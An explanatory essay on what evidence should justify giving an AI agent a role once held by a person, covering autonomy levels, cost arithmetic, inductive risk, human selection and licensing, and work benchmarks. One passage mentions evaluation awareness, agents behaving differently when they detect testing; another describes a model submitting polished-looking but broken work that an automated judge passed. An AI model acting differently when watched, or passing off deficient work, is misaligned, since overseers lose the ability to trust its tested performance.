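# What evidence should justify giving an AI agent a role previously held by a person

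## What handing over a role involves and what must be shown

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions over many steps. At an insurer, for example, an agent can look up a customer's account, compare it with the refund policy, issue the refund and send the letter, whereas a chatbot can only explain the policy. Employers, hospitals and regulators now have to decide when an agent may take over work that a person used to do. To decide well, they need evidence of how often the agent makes mistakes and how much harm the worst ones would do.

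The language model is only one part of an agent. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of research on agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) treat the model as one unit with its harness (the software that supplies instructions, memory, tools and permissions), the environment in which it works, and the person or institution that delegates authority to it. They cite coding research in which redesigning the interface changed an agent's performance while the model stayed the same. A test result therefore applies only to the configuration tested. If an insurer tests an agent with read-only access to its claims database and then lets it issue payments, it is deploying a configuration it has not tested.

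### What a role contains beyond its tasks

A task is a single piece of work with a defined result, such as deciding whether an insurance policy covers hail damage. A role is an ongoing responsibility for many tasks, and it includes noticing what needs doing without being asked and being accountable for the result. A handover transfers all or part of a role from a person to an agent.

The job description of a claims handler at a car insurer is mostly a list of tasks: read the accident report, check the policy, compare the repair estimate with usual prices, approve or refuse payment, and write to the customer. But in one week she might also notice three nearly identical estimates from the same garage, though no single claim looked odd and nobody had told her to compare them. When a letter about a dented door mentions in passing that the driver's neck still hurts, she might phone. She might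 see that a new clause is making her refuse claims the company surely meant to pay, and tell the people who wrote it. If a customer complains about a refusal eight months later, she has to explain it, and she could lose her job if she was careless.

Tasks are the part of a role that an examiner can score most easily, but even they are harder to score than they look. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) note in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that several outputs can be equally acceptable for the same request, and that an agent may pass a test on one run and fail it on the next. Noticing is even harder to test, because an examiner can plant a suspicious garage among the test claims, but only if they have already thought of that kind of oddity.

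Handing over a role also affects the parts of the organization that relied on the person who held it. Huo and colleagues describe a bank that gives loan approval to an agent, which can then introduce security, compliance or functional failures into the bank's other processes. They criticize organizations for automating such components in isolation. The person who used to approve the loans may have been catching another department's mistakes for years without anyone writing it down.

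### Degrees of handover

A handover can cover only some kinds of case, such as windshield claims under $1,000 but not injury claims. It can also give the agent more or less authority. The table shows how a $3,000 repair claim is handled at four levels of authority.

| Degree | What happens to the claim | Who can stop a mistake before the money goes out |
|---|---|---|
| The agent advises | The agent drafts a decision; the handler makes her own and pays | The handler, on every claim |
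| The agent acts after approval | The agent prepares the payment; the handler releases it | The handler, if she reads before she clicks |
| The agent acts under audit | The agent pays; an auditor later reads a sample of claims | Nobody, though the auditor may recover some of the money |
| The agent acts alone | The agent pays; nobody routinely looks | Nobody; mistakes surface through complaints |

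Scales like this are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote operation of undersea vehicles, and mentions the levels of driving automation as a later case. It adopts the five levels of *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which are named for the human's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An approver hears from the agent only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs consent. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch.

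*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* also treats keeping approvals meaningful as an open design problem for the approver level. A handler who releases four hundred payments a day has probably let the agent act alone, even if the procedure requires human approval. Zhu and Cai object to placing agents on a single ladder of autonomy because agents differ in authority, in how long they keep their goals and credentials, and in how directly their actions affect things that are hard to undo, and each of these matters separately.

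Most handovers so far have involved individual tasks rather than whole jobs. In a July 2026 survey of 1,106 employed US adults, 20% said that AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor (Epoch AI, *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI*, 2026). Losses of whole jobs look much rarer. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a US Census Bureau survey from the winter of 2025–26, found AI-related falls in employment at only 2% of firms. It also found that 71% of the firms that had replaced any employee tasks with AI had replaced only a small number. AI-related layoffs are rising from a low base. In the New York Fed's regional survey of August 2026, 4% of service firms had laid off workers because of AI in the previous six months, up from 1% a year earlier (Liberty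 Street Economics, *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs*, 2026).

Company announcements make the replacement of people by AI look more widespread, but a company's stated reason for a layoff does not show that an agent now holds the role. CAIS's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (2026) cites a count of more than 100,000 US job cuts that companies attributed to AI in the first half of 2026.

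### Four ways of gathering evidence

An organization can test whether an agent is ready in four main ways, which it can combine. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, scored before the agent does real work. In a shadow deployment, the agent runs on live cases, but its decisions have no effect. The handler settles each claim as before, and the insurer compares the two decisions afterward. A staged rollout expands the agent's authority or its share of cases in steps, each conditional on results. A probation period is a fixed time in which the agent holds the whole role under closer observation and the employer can easily remove it.

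### The expected cost of a case

Whatever the method, the results have to feed a decision, and in its simplest form the decision compares the expected cost of a case under the person with the expected cost under the agent:

expected cost per case = running cost + (ordinary failure rate × ordinary loss) + (severe failure rate × severe loss)

A failure rate is the share of cases in which the result is wrong or harmful. Severe failures get their own term in the sum because they can outweigh all the other terms. These rare failures, called the error tail, do far more harm than an ordinary mistake.

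Suppose a person costs $8 a case and makes a $200 error in 1% of cases, for an expected total of $10 a case. An agent costs $1 a case and makes a $200 error in 0.5% of cases, for a total of $2 before severe failures. Assume that the person never causes a severe failure and that each one the agent causes costs $1 million. Every severe failure per million cases then adds $1 to the agent's expected cost per case, so the agent is worth using only if it causes fewer than 8 per million. At exactly that rate, an office with 50,000 claims a year would see a severe failure about every two and a half years.

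The agent in this example makes half as many ordinary errors as the person and costs an eighth as much to run, but it could still cost the insurer more overall. Its everyday accuracy has little effect on the limit for its severe failure rate. If its ordinary failure rate rose to 1%, the same as the person's, the limit would fall from 8 per million to 7, and if it made no ordinary errors, the limit would rise to 9. The size of the severe loss matters far more. The limit is 0.8 per million for a $10 million loss and 80 per million for a $100,000 loss. An insurer could therefore measure everyday accuracy very precisely and still not know whether to hand over the role, because the decision depends on a severe failure rate so low that it would take hundreds of thousands of cases without a severe failure to establish it.

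The same arithmetic can be used to compare the costs of different degrees of handover. Suppose, again using an invented figure, that checking each payment before it goes out costs $3 of a handler's time. Leaving aside the ordinary errors she would catch, the check pays for itself only if it prevents more than 3 severe failures per million cases. If a tired reviewer prevents only one, her checks cost more than they save, even if her presence is reassuring.

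Two of the inputs are doubtful. One is the assumption that the person has a perfect record. If handlers cause 3 severe failures per million, the agent's limit rises from 8 to 11, so the limit depends heavily on which human record is used. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes this comparison in its definition of marginal risk. In its worked case, the evaluation of tenders, marginal risk is the risk of the process with AI minus the risk of the existing all-human process.

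The expected-cost rule also reduces risk to a single dollar figure, though in that definition risk has many dimensions, including fairness, privacy and security as well as cost. Somebody has to decide what a wrongly refused claim costs, and whether to count the customer's loss or only the insurer's.

### How much evidence is enough

Tests can make it more or less likely that the agent's severe failure rate is below 8 per million, but they cannot prove it. Someone has to decide when it is likely enough, and philosophers of science have argued for decades about whether that decision depends on evidence alone.

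*The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) is the classic statement of the view that the evidence needed to accept a hypothesis depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. The philosopher Richard Rudner starts from the premise that scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work. Since no evidence ever completely verifies a hypothesis, they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. We rightly demand far more confidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective, though the statistics may be the same.

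This is called the argument from inductive risk. Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, takes the term "inductive risk" from the philosopher Carl Hempel and defines it as the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Suppose the insurer knows that the claims agent either never fails severely or does so 50 times per million cases, and that each severe failure costs $1 million. If the agent never fails severely, handing over saves $8 a case. If the agent fails at that rate, handing over loses $42 a case, which is the $50 cost of severe failures less the $8 saved. The handover is therefore worth making as long as the chance that the agent fails at that rate is below 16%. If a severe failure cost $10 million instead, the tolerable chance would drop to 1.6%, even though the evidence about the agent would be the same.

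The best-known objection to including values in the assessment comes from Richard Jeffrey, who held that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave accepting or rejecting them to whoever has to act. On this view, the tester would report a failure rate with its upper confidence bound (the highest failure rate still compatible with the test results at a stated confidence, commonly 95%), and the insurer would decide whether it is good enough. Rudner had anticipated this objection. He argued that stating a probability already means accepting the hypothesis that the probability has that value, and that accepting this hypothesis requires the same value judgment.

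That reply is a little hasty, and not everyone accepts it. In *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, Henschen (2021) holds that the argument's defenders, including Douglas, have refuted neither Jeffrey nor Isaac Levi. Levi objected that the argument confuses decisions about what to believe with decisions about how to act. His objection has less force here, since everyone would agree that a handover is an action. Jeffrey's objection is more relevant because it describes a sensible division of labor. The people who test an agent should not also decide how much harm to customers is tolerable.

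But the division can never be complete, and Douglas has the better argument on this point. She observes that scientists take inductive risks well before they report a result, when they choose a method, classify ambiguous data and interpret what they find, and that the people who later use the number never see those choices. A tester of the claims agent has to decide whether a refusal that the company reversed on appeal counts as a failure, and whether a late payment that cost someone a car was ordinary or severe. Someone also had to choose the 95% figure. Each choice makes one kind of mistake more likely and the other less likely. It is reasonable to ask testers to state these choices, so that the person who signs for the handover can disagree with them.

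### Delay and reversibility

A stricter standard of proof can do harm by keeping out an agent that should have the role. Douglas points out that, for any given test, a stricter standard means fewer false positives but more false negatives, and that only a better test, such as one with a larger sample, reduces both. In the invented example, an insurer with 100,000 claims a year that waits twelve months for more evidence about a harmless agent gives up $800,000, and its customers face twice as many ordinary errors during that time as they would with the agent. In a hospital with a long waiting list, delay could do much worse harm than losing money.

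Testing also takes computing and staff time, and it can interfere with the system's use. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) counts these among the burdens of an evaluation, and proposes that an evaluation is necessary only if no other is at least as effective with a lower burden. It adds that where the evidence on effectiveness is incomplete, someone has to judge whether the remaining differences matter, so choosing a test also involves a value judgment.

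An organization needs less advance proof for a handover it can undo. In the earlier example of two possible agents, with a severe failure costing $1 million, the insurer might be able to recognize a bad agent after 5,000 claims and take the work back. A bad agent would then cost it $210,000 in expectation, while a good one would stay and save $800,000 over the year. The trial would be worth making if the insurer put the chance of a bad agent at no more than 79%, compared with 16% if the handover were irreversible.

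The insurer may not recognize a bad agent during the trial. At 50 severe failures per million claims, a trial of 5,000 has only about a one-in-five chance of producing one, so the insurer would usually see none. It would need some earlier sign of trouble, such as near misses that a reviewer caught. It would also need someone to take the work back, which gets harder once the handlers have left or lost practice. Even then, some of the agent's actions may be impossible to undo. While an insurer can often recover a mistaken payment, a hospital cannot reverse a mistaken dose. Zhu and Cai therefore ask for stronger evidence and controls where an agent's effects are difficult to reverse. They would widen its powers only where the evidence shows, among other things, that someone can detect its failures and recover from them.

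## How people are judged fit for a role

As with AI agents, employers have to give people authority before knowing how often they will be wrong. An insurer hiring a claims handler, for example, relies on interviews, tests and past work to decide whether to trust her with money and customers. Psychologists have studied such methods for about a century and found that they predict performance only modestly. Professions in which mistakes can kill also require a long period of supervision before anyone may work alone.

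### How well selection methods predict performance

The standard measure of a selection method is its predictive validity, the correlation between candidates' scores and their later job performance, usually as rated by a supervisor. A correlation of 0 means the scores don't help predict performance, and a correlation of 1 means they predict it perfectly. If scores and performance both follow bell curves, a validity of 0.42 means that the higher scorer of two randomly chosen candidates will turn out to be the better worker about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for a choice made by coin toss.

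For more than twenty years, the usual figures came from a 1998 summary by the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. They estimated three methods at above 0.50: work samples, in which the candidate does a piece of the job; tests of general cognitive ability; and structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same job-related questions. In 2022, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues reworked the evidence in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* and lowered most of the leading estimates by roughly 0.10 to 0.20. The table uses the comparison from their 2023 paper, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*. Its last column is calculated from the 2022 estimate using the bell-curve assumption.

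| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Level that 90% of settings should exceed | Chance that the better scorer is the better worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 61% |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 56% |
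| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 | 52% |

Most of the fall in estimated validity for cognitive tests comes from one statistical correction. An employer can observe the later performance only of people it hired. If it hired on the test, the low scorers are missing and the remaining scores are closer together, so the correlation between scores and performance looks weaker than it would among all applicants. Researchers therefore scale it back up. When an employer takes the top half of applicants on a test, the spread of scores shrinks to 60% of what it was, and the correction raises the observed correlation by about two-thirds.

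But about four in five studies gave the test to people already in the job, whose employers had chosen them in some other way. Scores in such a group are usually spread at least 90% as widely as among applicants, so there is little to correct. Sackett and colleagues showed that earlier summaries had applied the large correction to these studies too.

Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025) object in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"* that the revision compares corrected figures for some methods with uncorrected figures for others, so a gap between two methods may come from the correction alone. They would treat all the methods alike. Sackett and colleagues had answered an earlier critique in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, endorsing correction whenever researchers have the information to do it. Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025) still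 support using cognitive tests in hiring in *In defence of cognitive ability testing*.

The objection weakens the ranking, and 0.42 and 0.40 were already too close to rank. The lower figure for cognitive tests looks more solid. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) pooled 153 samples from this century, covering 40,740 people, and found a correlation of 0.16 before corrections and 0.22 after them. A correction would have to more than triple the raw figure to reach the earlier 0.51. The correlation may look weak partly because supervisors' ratings reflect the rater as well as the person rated. *Do selection tests really work better than we think they do* discusses this possibility.

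The methods at the top of the table all stay close to the job itself. Employers can also combine methods, and Sackett and colleagues calculate that six together reach a validity of about 0.61. Even then, the better scorer of two candidates would turn out to be the worse worker 29% of the time. (The evidence on trial periods in the job is too thin to place them in the table.)

### How doctors earn independence

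A US doctor goes through several rounds of selection and then works for years under supervision. To license doctors, state medical boards rely mainly on the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which has three steps. Candidates normally take two steps in medical school and the third during residency, the period of supervised work in a specialty. Most then take another exam from their specialty's board.

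*Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (Abulela, Jurich and colleagues, 2025) linked 1,744 Pennsylvania doctors' scores on these examinations to the records of about 151,000 hospital patients. Each standard deviation increase in a doctor's score, roughly the gap between an average doctor and one in the top sixth, was associated with 6% lower odds of a patient dying in the hospital. However, differences between doctors accounted for only about 5% of the variation in mortality, and differences between hospitals accounted for 12%.

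Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, compared the specialty examination with the ratings that residency programs give their own trainees. They followed 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors through 455,120 hospital stays. Patients of doctors in the top quarter on the examination were 8% less likely to die within seven days than patients of those in the bottom quarter, or about 3 fewer deaths per 1,000 stays. The programs' ratings had no significant association with deaths, readmissions or any other outcome in the study, although the raters had watched the trainees work.

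Boards that set examinations have an interest in such results. Abulela and colleagues did their study within the National Board of Medical Examiners, a sponsor of the USMLE, and Gray works for the American Board of Internal Medicine, which promoted the finding in *Certification exam scores for new doctors are associated with fewer deaths*. A British study, *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance*, similarly found that doctors who did badly in postgraduate examinations were more likely to face professional sanctions later. None of this proves that greater knowledge saved the patients. *Decoupling the United States Medical Licensing Examinations (USMLEs) From the Medical Curriculum* objects that crediting the results of hospital care to one doctor's score is an oversimplification, because the work is cooperative.

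Residency programs also have to decide when a trainee may act alone. Many now do this through entrustable professional activities, which are pieces of real work such as caring for a healthy newborn or resuscitating a child. *Curated Collections for Clinician Educators* contrasts these with older methods based on competencies, which describe the learner rather than the work. Supervisors withdraw from one activity at a time, so a resident may care for newborns with her supervisor available by phone but still have someone beside her during a resuscitation.

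Schumacher, West and colleagues (2020), in *Longitudinal Assessment of Resident Performance Using Entrustable Professional Activities*, tried this with 1,987 pediatric residents at 23 programs. For most activities they used an eight-level scale. At level one the resident only watches. At level two she works together with the supervisor, and at level three she does the work herself with the supervisor in the room. At level four the supervisor waits nearby and double-checks all of her findings, and at level five only the key ones. At level six the supervisor is a phone call away. At level seven the resident works unsupervised, and at level eight she can supervise others. The scale resembles the degrees of handover for an agent, except that each resident has a separate level for every activity.

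The programs' own committees judged at least 90% of residents ready to work unsupervised by the end of training on only 8 of the 17 activities. For common behavioral and mental health problems, they judged 58% ready. Yet as *Factors Affecting Entrustment and Autonomy in Emergency Medicine* points out, residents begin independent practice the day they graduate, and supervisors' earlier decisions to trust them are mostly tacit and vary widely.

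### How airlines check pilots

Regulators qualify an airline pilot for one type of aircraft at a time. A US pilot normally needs 1,500 flying hours before she can fly an airliner as captain or first officer. She then trains, mostly in a simulator, for a type rating, the qualification for a particular type such as the Airbus A320. At the end, an examiner simulates an engine failure during takeoff, makes her abandon another takeoff, has her land on one engine, and grades her handling against published tolerances.

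A pilot who has finished the simulator course can carry passengers, but at first a training captain flies in the other seat. During this supervised line flying, she encounters situations that the course mostly leaves out, such as a sick passenger, a late change of runway or a delay that uses up the fuel margin. A senior pilot then observes her on a normal flight before the airline lets her fly with ordinary colleagues.

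Checks can continue for as long as a person holds a role. In Europe, airline pilots take a proficiency check in a simulator every six months and a line check, on a normal flight, every year. A pilot who fails a check must retrain and pass before carrying passengers again. Pilots must also have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days.

Engine failure on takeoff is so rare that many pilots never experience it on a real flight, so an airline that relied on supervised flights would learn almost nothing about how its pilots would handle it. A simulator can test how they respond, but only to emergencies that someone thought to program.

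### When a model passes the examination

Language models now pass professional exams too. In *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026), the strongest models beat the human-expert baseline on USMLE-style questions. Suppose a hospital is considering an agent built on such a model for a junior doctor's role, and the vendor offers the exam result as evidence.

A model's result on a medical exam is useful, because a model that failed would be a poor candidate. But the studies that link exam scores to patient deaths compared doctors with other doctors. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that a human test's questions, scoring and interpretation depend on the population its designers validated it for, and can fail outside that population. A doctor who passes also has many relevant qualities that nobody tested.

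Examiners don't need to test what they can safely assume of anyone who has reached the exam. Hardly any written exam checks whether a candidate who decides a blood test is necessary will then order it, but an agent has to be tested on this. *KlinikeBench* (2026) scored 31 models on 333 simulated cases in which they had to question the patient, take clinical actions through tools and reach a diagnosis. Claude Opus 5, the best of them, got the diagnosis right in 90.7% of cases but met every requirement in only 29.4%. GPT-5.3-codex got the diagnosis right in 84.4% and met every requirement in 3.6%.

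A common explanation for models' low scores on clinical work is that they fail to gather information. Examiners put the case together in advance, and *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) includes this among the assumptions that break down on a ward, where doctors start without all the facts. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) goes further, arguing that models know what to ask but lack the objective of asking. The *KlinikeBench* results fit that only partly. Claude Opus 5 covered 89.9% of the questions that a doctor must ask, but it completed the required tool actions in only 44.1% of cases. Before counting the low overall score against the agent, a hospital would also need to know how many of the same cases its own doctors would complete in full.

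Scores also depend on the format of the questions. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the answer choices, mean accuracy across the models they tested fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and the two largest drops came from models specialized for medicine. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) restructured multiple-choice questions to make guessing and elimination less useful, and their best model's score fell by 28 to 31 percentage points. People also find open questions harder, but a doctor has had years to show colleagues that she can work without answer choices.

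Examiners also rarely score whether a candidate knows when to doubt an answer. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) used the Spanish residency examination to test models small enough to run on a single workstation. Medical training made the models less overconfident but also less accurate, and no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Larger models may be better at this, but their examination scores would not show it.

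*ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven systems on real patient cases, each with a feature that clinicians expected to defeat pattern matching, and reports poor results for all seven. Because the clinicians chose the cases for their difficulty, the results show that such failures happen but not how often they would happen on a ward.

Licensing also depends on people staying much the same from one year to the next. People do change through forgetting, illness and age, but usually slowly enough for a check every six months to catch it. An agent is steadier in that a fixed model doesn't get tired or forget its training. But the vendor can replace the model overnight, and the hospital can change the agent's instructions or tools. In *Generative Language Models in Medical Education*, Patil, Karabacak and colleagues (2026) apply the idea of entrustment to AI and name this as a limit of the comparison with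 trainees. Trust in a trainee grows as she learns from correction, whereas an AI system may get worse without warning when its developer updates it, so someone has to keep verifying it.

The type rating is a better model than the medical license because it ties the qualification to a particular machine, but it leaves open how large a change requires a new test. Regulators let pilots of the previous 737 fly the Boeing 737 MAX under the same type rating after a short computer course. The MAX had new software that could push the nose down when a single sensor failed, and most pilots had never heard of it. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. A hospital that accepts a vendor's "minor update" without retesting makes the same kind of judgment, usually with less information than the regulators had.

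Hiring several people spreads the risk of misjudging one of them. Doctors who trained at the same school share some blind spots, but if a hospital takes on twenty residents, some may still handle a case that another gets wrong. If it runs twenty copies of one agent instead, they can all fail on the same case.

Tests mostly show what people can do while they are trying hard. Psychologists call this maximum performance, as opposed to typical performance, which is the average over a long period. In US Army research in the 1980s, which Sackett and colleagues describe, soldiers carried out tasks such as fixing a broken radio while a trained observer ticked off each step. When no one is observing, employers rely partly on the consequences of carelessness. A careless doctor, for example, can lose their job, their license and their standing with colleagues.

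An agent has nothing comparable at stake. A regulator could withdraw its approval, as some proposals to license AI would allow, but the loss would fall on the company that sells it. The agent may still be careful because its developer trained it to be, and it won't become careless out of boredom late in a long shift. But it may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Agents can therefore also have a gap between maximum and typical performance, though for a different reason, and the hospital can't count on self-interest to narrow it.

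### Is it a double standard to ask more of agents?

The obvious objection is that nobody holds people to this standard. Employers hire claims handlers after an interview that picks the better of two candidates less than two-thirds of the time. Residency programs give ratings that have no visible relation to whether patients live, and they graduate pediatricians whom their own committees would still supervise. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* opposes letting models work autonomously, but it reports that an OpenAI model outperformed attending physicians on real emergency department cases in a blinded comparison. A hospital that asks an agent for proof it has never asked of a doctor may be giving patients worse care to preserve a habit.

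Weak tests can be good enough for people because so much is known about them beforehand. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of competent candidates and 30% of incompetent ones pass an examination. If 95% of medical graduates are competent before they take it, a graduate who passes has a 98% chance of being competent. If a hospital knows little about a new kind of agent, it might start at 50%, and the same pass would raise that only to 75%. The agent would have to pass four independent tests of that quality before the hospital could be as confident in it as in the graduate. The same standard of confidence can therefore require more evidence from one candidate than from another.

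The reply is sound, but it depends entirely on the starting figure, and a hospital that dislikes the idea of agents could always pick a lower one. The hospital should therefore have to say which assumption it doubts. If it is worried about updates, it can fix the version and retest after each change, and after that the worry no longer justifies keeping the agent out. If it doubts that the agent will order the tests it recommends, it can measure that directly.

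Some common assumptions about doctors are also untrue. A hospital applies a double standard if it demands proof of readiness on all 17 pediatric activities from an agent when many of its new pediatricians lack it, unless it can point to a relevant difference. One possible difference is that a new pediatrician who can't handle a case will usually notice and call a colleague. The hospital can test this by giving both pediatricians and agents cases they should refer to someone else. Extra testing is also more practical for an agent, which can work through ten thousand practice cases before its first day, far more than a hospital could ask of a doctor.

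## Benchmarks run before deployment

Most organizations will begin with a benchmark. It costs much less than a trial on real customers, and a buyer can compare several agents on identical work. The result is usually a single percentage. To know whether it is relevant to a claims desk or a hospital ward, the buyer has to look at how the benchmark's developers chose the tasks and defined success.

### How a work benchmark is built

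*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of office work, covers 44 occupations whose work is mostly digital, drawn from the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in all. In one task, a supervisor at a private investigation firm has to combine two field investigators' reports into a single report on an insurance claim.

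A professional then does each task, which takes about seven hours on average, and the result becomes the human reference. According to Epoch AI, another expert gets the task and two unlabeled deliverables, one from the model and one from the professional, and ranks them. The score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties.

In February 2026 the top model, GPT-5.2 Pro, won 60% of comparisons and tied 14%, for a score of 74%. If its work had been as good as the professionals' and ties had stayed at 14%, it would have scored 57%, so the graders clearly preferred the model's work. The score doesn't measure how much of that work was fit to send to a client, because a losing spreadsheet may still be usable and a winning one may only have been better than a professional's poor work. It also counts a loss for an ugly layout the same as a loss for quoting a tenth of the right price.

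The choice of occupations is also disputed. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) call it a mistake to pick fields by their share of GDP. Their own benchmark covers fields such as chip design and quantitative trading, where they expect the most capable models to matter most. An insurer replacing a claims handler would learn little from either benchmark's average, because both include many kinds of work that a claims handler doesn't do. It would want the results for the closest occupation, for which GDPval has only 30 tasks. With so few tasks, a score of 74% is compatible with a true rate from about 56% to 86%.

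### Why one benchmark gave 74% and another 4%

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests AI agents on work that clients have already bought. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI collected 550 finished projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork and kept 240. The projects kept include a redesigned engagement ring, a one-minute cartoon advertisement for a tree-care company and a floor plan with rendered views of a bathroom. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, three evaluators compare the agent's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

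| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, which professionals wrote for the test | 240, which clients had paid freelancers to do |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, presentations | 3D models, video, graphics, audio |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| What the graders see | Two unlabeled deliverables | The agent's work beside the human reference |
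| What counts as success | The agent's work wins or ties | A reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good |
| Top score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

The scoring rules can't explain a 70-point gap, because both benchmarks test whether the agent's work is at least as good as a professional's. RLI's graders know which work is the human's, but that would hardly make an agent fail more than a few extra tasks.

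Length looks like a better explanation. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, attributed RLI's low scores partly to the longer projects. But when CAIS sorted the projects by how long they had taken the freelancers, success rates stayed flat or rose slightly with length, as it reported in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Brand and Burnham also reviewed a third benchmark, APEX-Agents, whose tasks take experts only about two hours, and the top score there was 30%. (Its developers had revised the tasks to make them harder for models, so this is weaker evidence.)

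The type of output probably matters much more. Agents were already good at text and spreadsheets but poor at most things that a client has to look at or listen to. They also had to use free substitutes for Photoshop, which doesn't run on the Linux desktop that the testers gave them, and in the first tests they had only an hour for each project. Scale Labs found that 46% of failed projects were of amateur quality and 36% were incomplete, with missing files or videos that stopped early.

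RLI scores have since climbed quickly. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025, and Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 16.1% in July 2026, according to *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026). *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 新智元, reports that US export controls interrupted that test after 218 of the 240 projects. CAIS now gives the score as 15.8%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, scored 41.3%, compared with 17.9% for its immediate predecessor. In the same comparison, Opus 5.5 scored 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra 20.8%, a difference of one project.

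Later GDPval results are harder to compare with the 74%. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs the public tasks, but it ranks models against one another, not against professionals. In September 2026, it also found that GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task and Claude Fable 5.1 took 60 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), which helps a buyer estimate running costs.

The rise in RLI scores by July came partly from better models and partly from better tools and larger budgets. CAIS gave each agent up to 24 hours per project, access to more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that critiqued the work until it found no more problems or the budget ran out. Fable 5's budget was $150 per project, compared with $30 for the agents at launch. An employer with a smaller budget and no second agent to critique the work shouldn't expect the same score.

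The budget also affects whether the agent is worth using. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 on every project, each acceptable one would have cost about $950, because the failures cost money too. Clients had paid freelancers an average of $633. At a success rate of 41.3%, the same spending would come to about $363 per acceptable project, not including the cost of checking which projects are acceptable.

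Grading is also expensive, so CAIS tried to automate it. Its automated judge opened both deliverables and inspected them as a client would. CAIS tuned the judge to match human graders on earlier models, then used it on newer ones. There it passed more than twice as many projects as the human graders did: 17.9% against 6.3% for GPT-5.5, and 18.8% against 8.3% for Opus 4.8. In the bathroom project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was bare and malformed, which a grader could discover only by opening the 3D file. The judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so an employer could use such a judge to choose between two agents, but not to decide whether either is good enough.

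Human grading also has weaknesses. Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement between RLI's evaluators, but high agreement was easy to reach when agents failed almost every project. Two graders who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time. Epoch AI's verdict on the benchmark's quality, given on its *Remote Labor Index* page, is "Not enough info".

### What finished tasks leave out

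Brand and Burnham argued in February 2026 that even very high scores on these benchmarks wouldn't show that an agent could do a whole job. In both GDPval and RLI, the agent gets one complete brief and returns one finished product, and RLI leaves out any project that needs direct contact with the client. A person in an office has to find out what the client wants, pick the relevant files out of thousands and remember what the company's policies allow. Brand and Burnham expect agents with high scores to change jobs as coding agents changed programming, with people spending less time producing work and more time delegating and checking it.

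Their argument doesn't depend on the scores being low, so the jump to 41.3% doesn't refute it. But it applies more strongly to some handovers than to others. A company that buys one-off animations from freelancers is buying something close to what RLI measures, so the score is fairly direct evidence for that company. The score is hardly evidence at all for the parts of a claims handler's role that no brief describes.

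An organization can include more of the context by testing agents on its own work. Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks its staff do regularly, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results by the standards they would apply to an employee. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, but Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the two newer models didn't meet the standard either.

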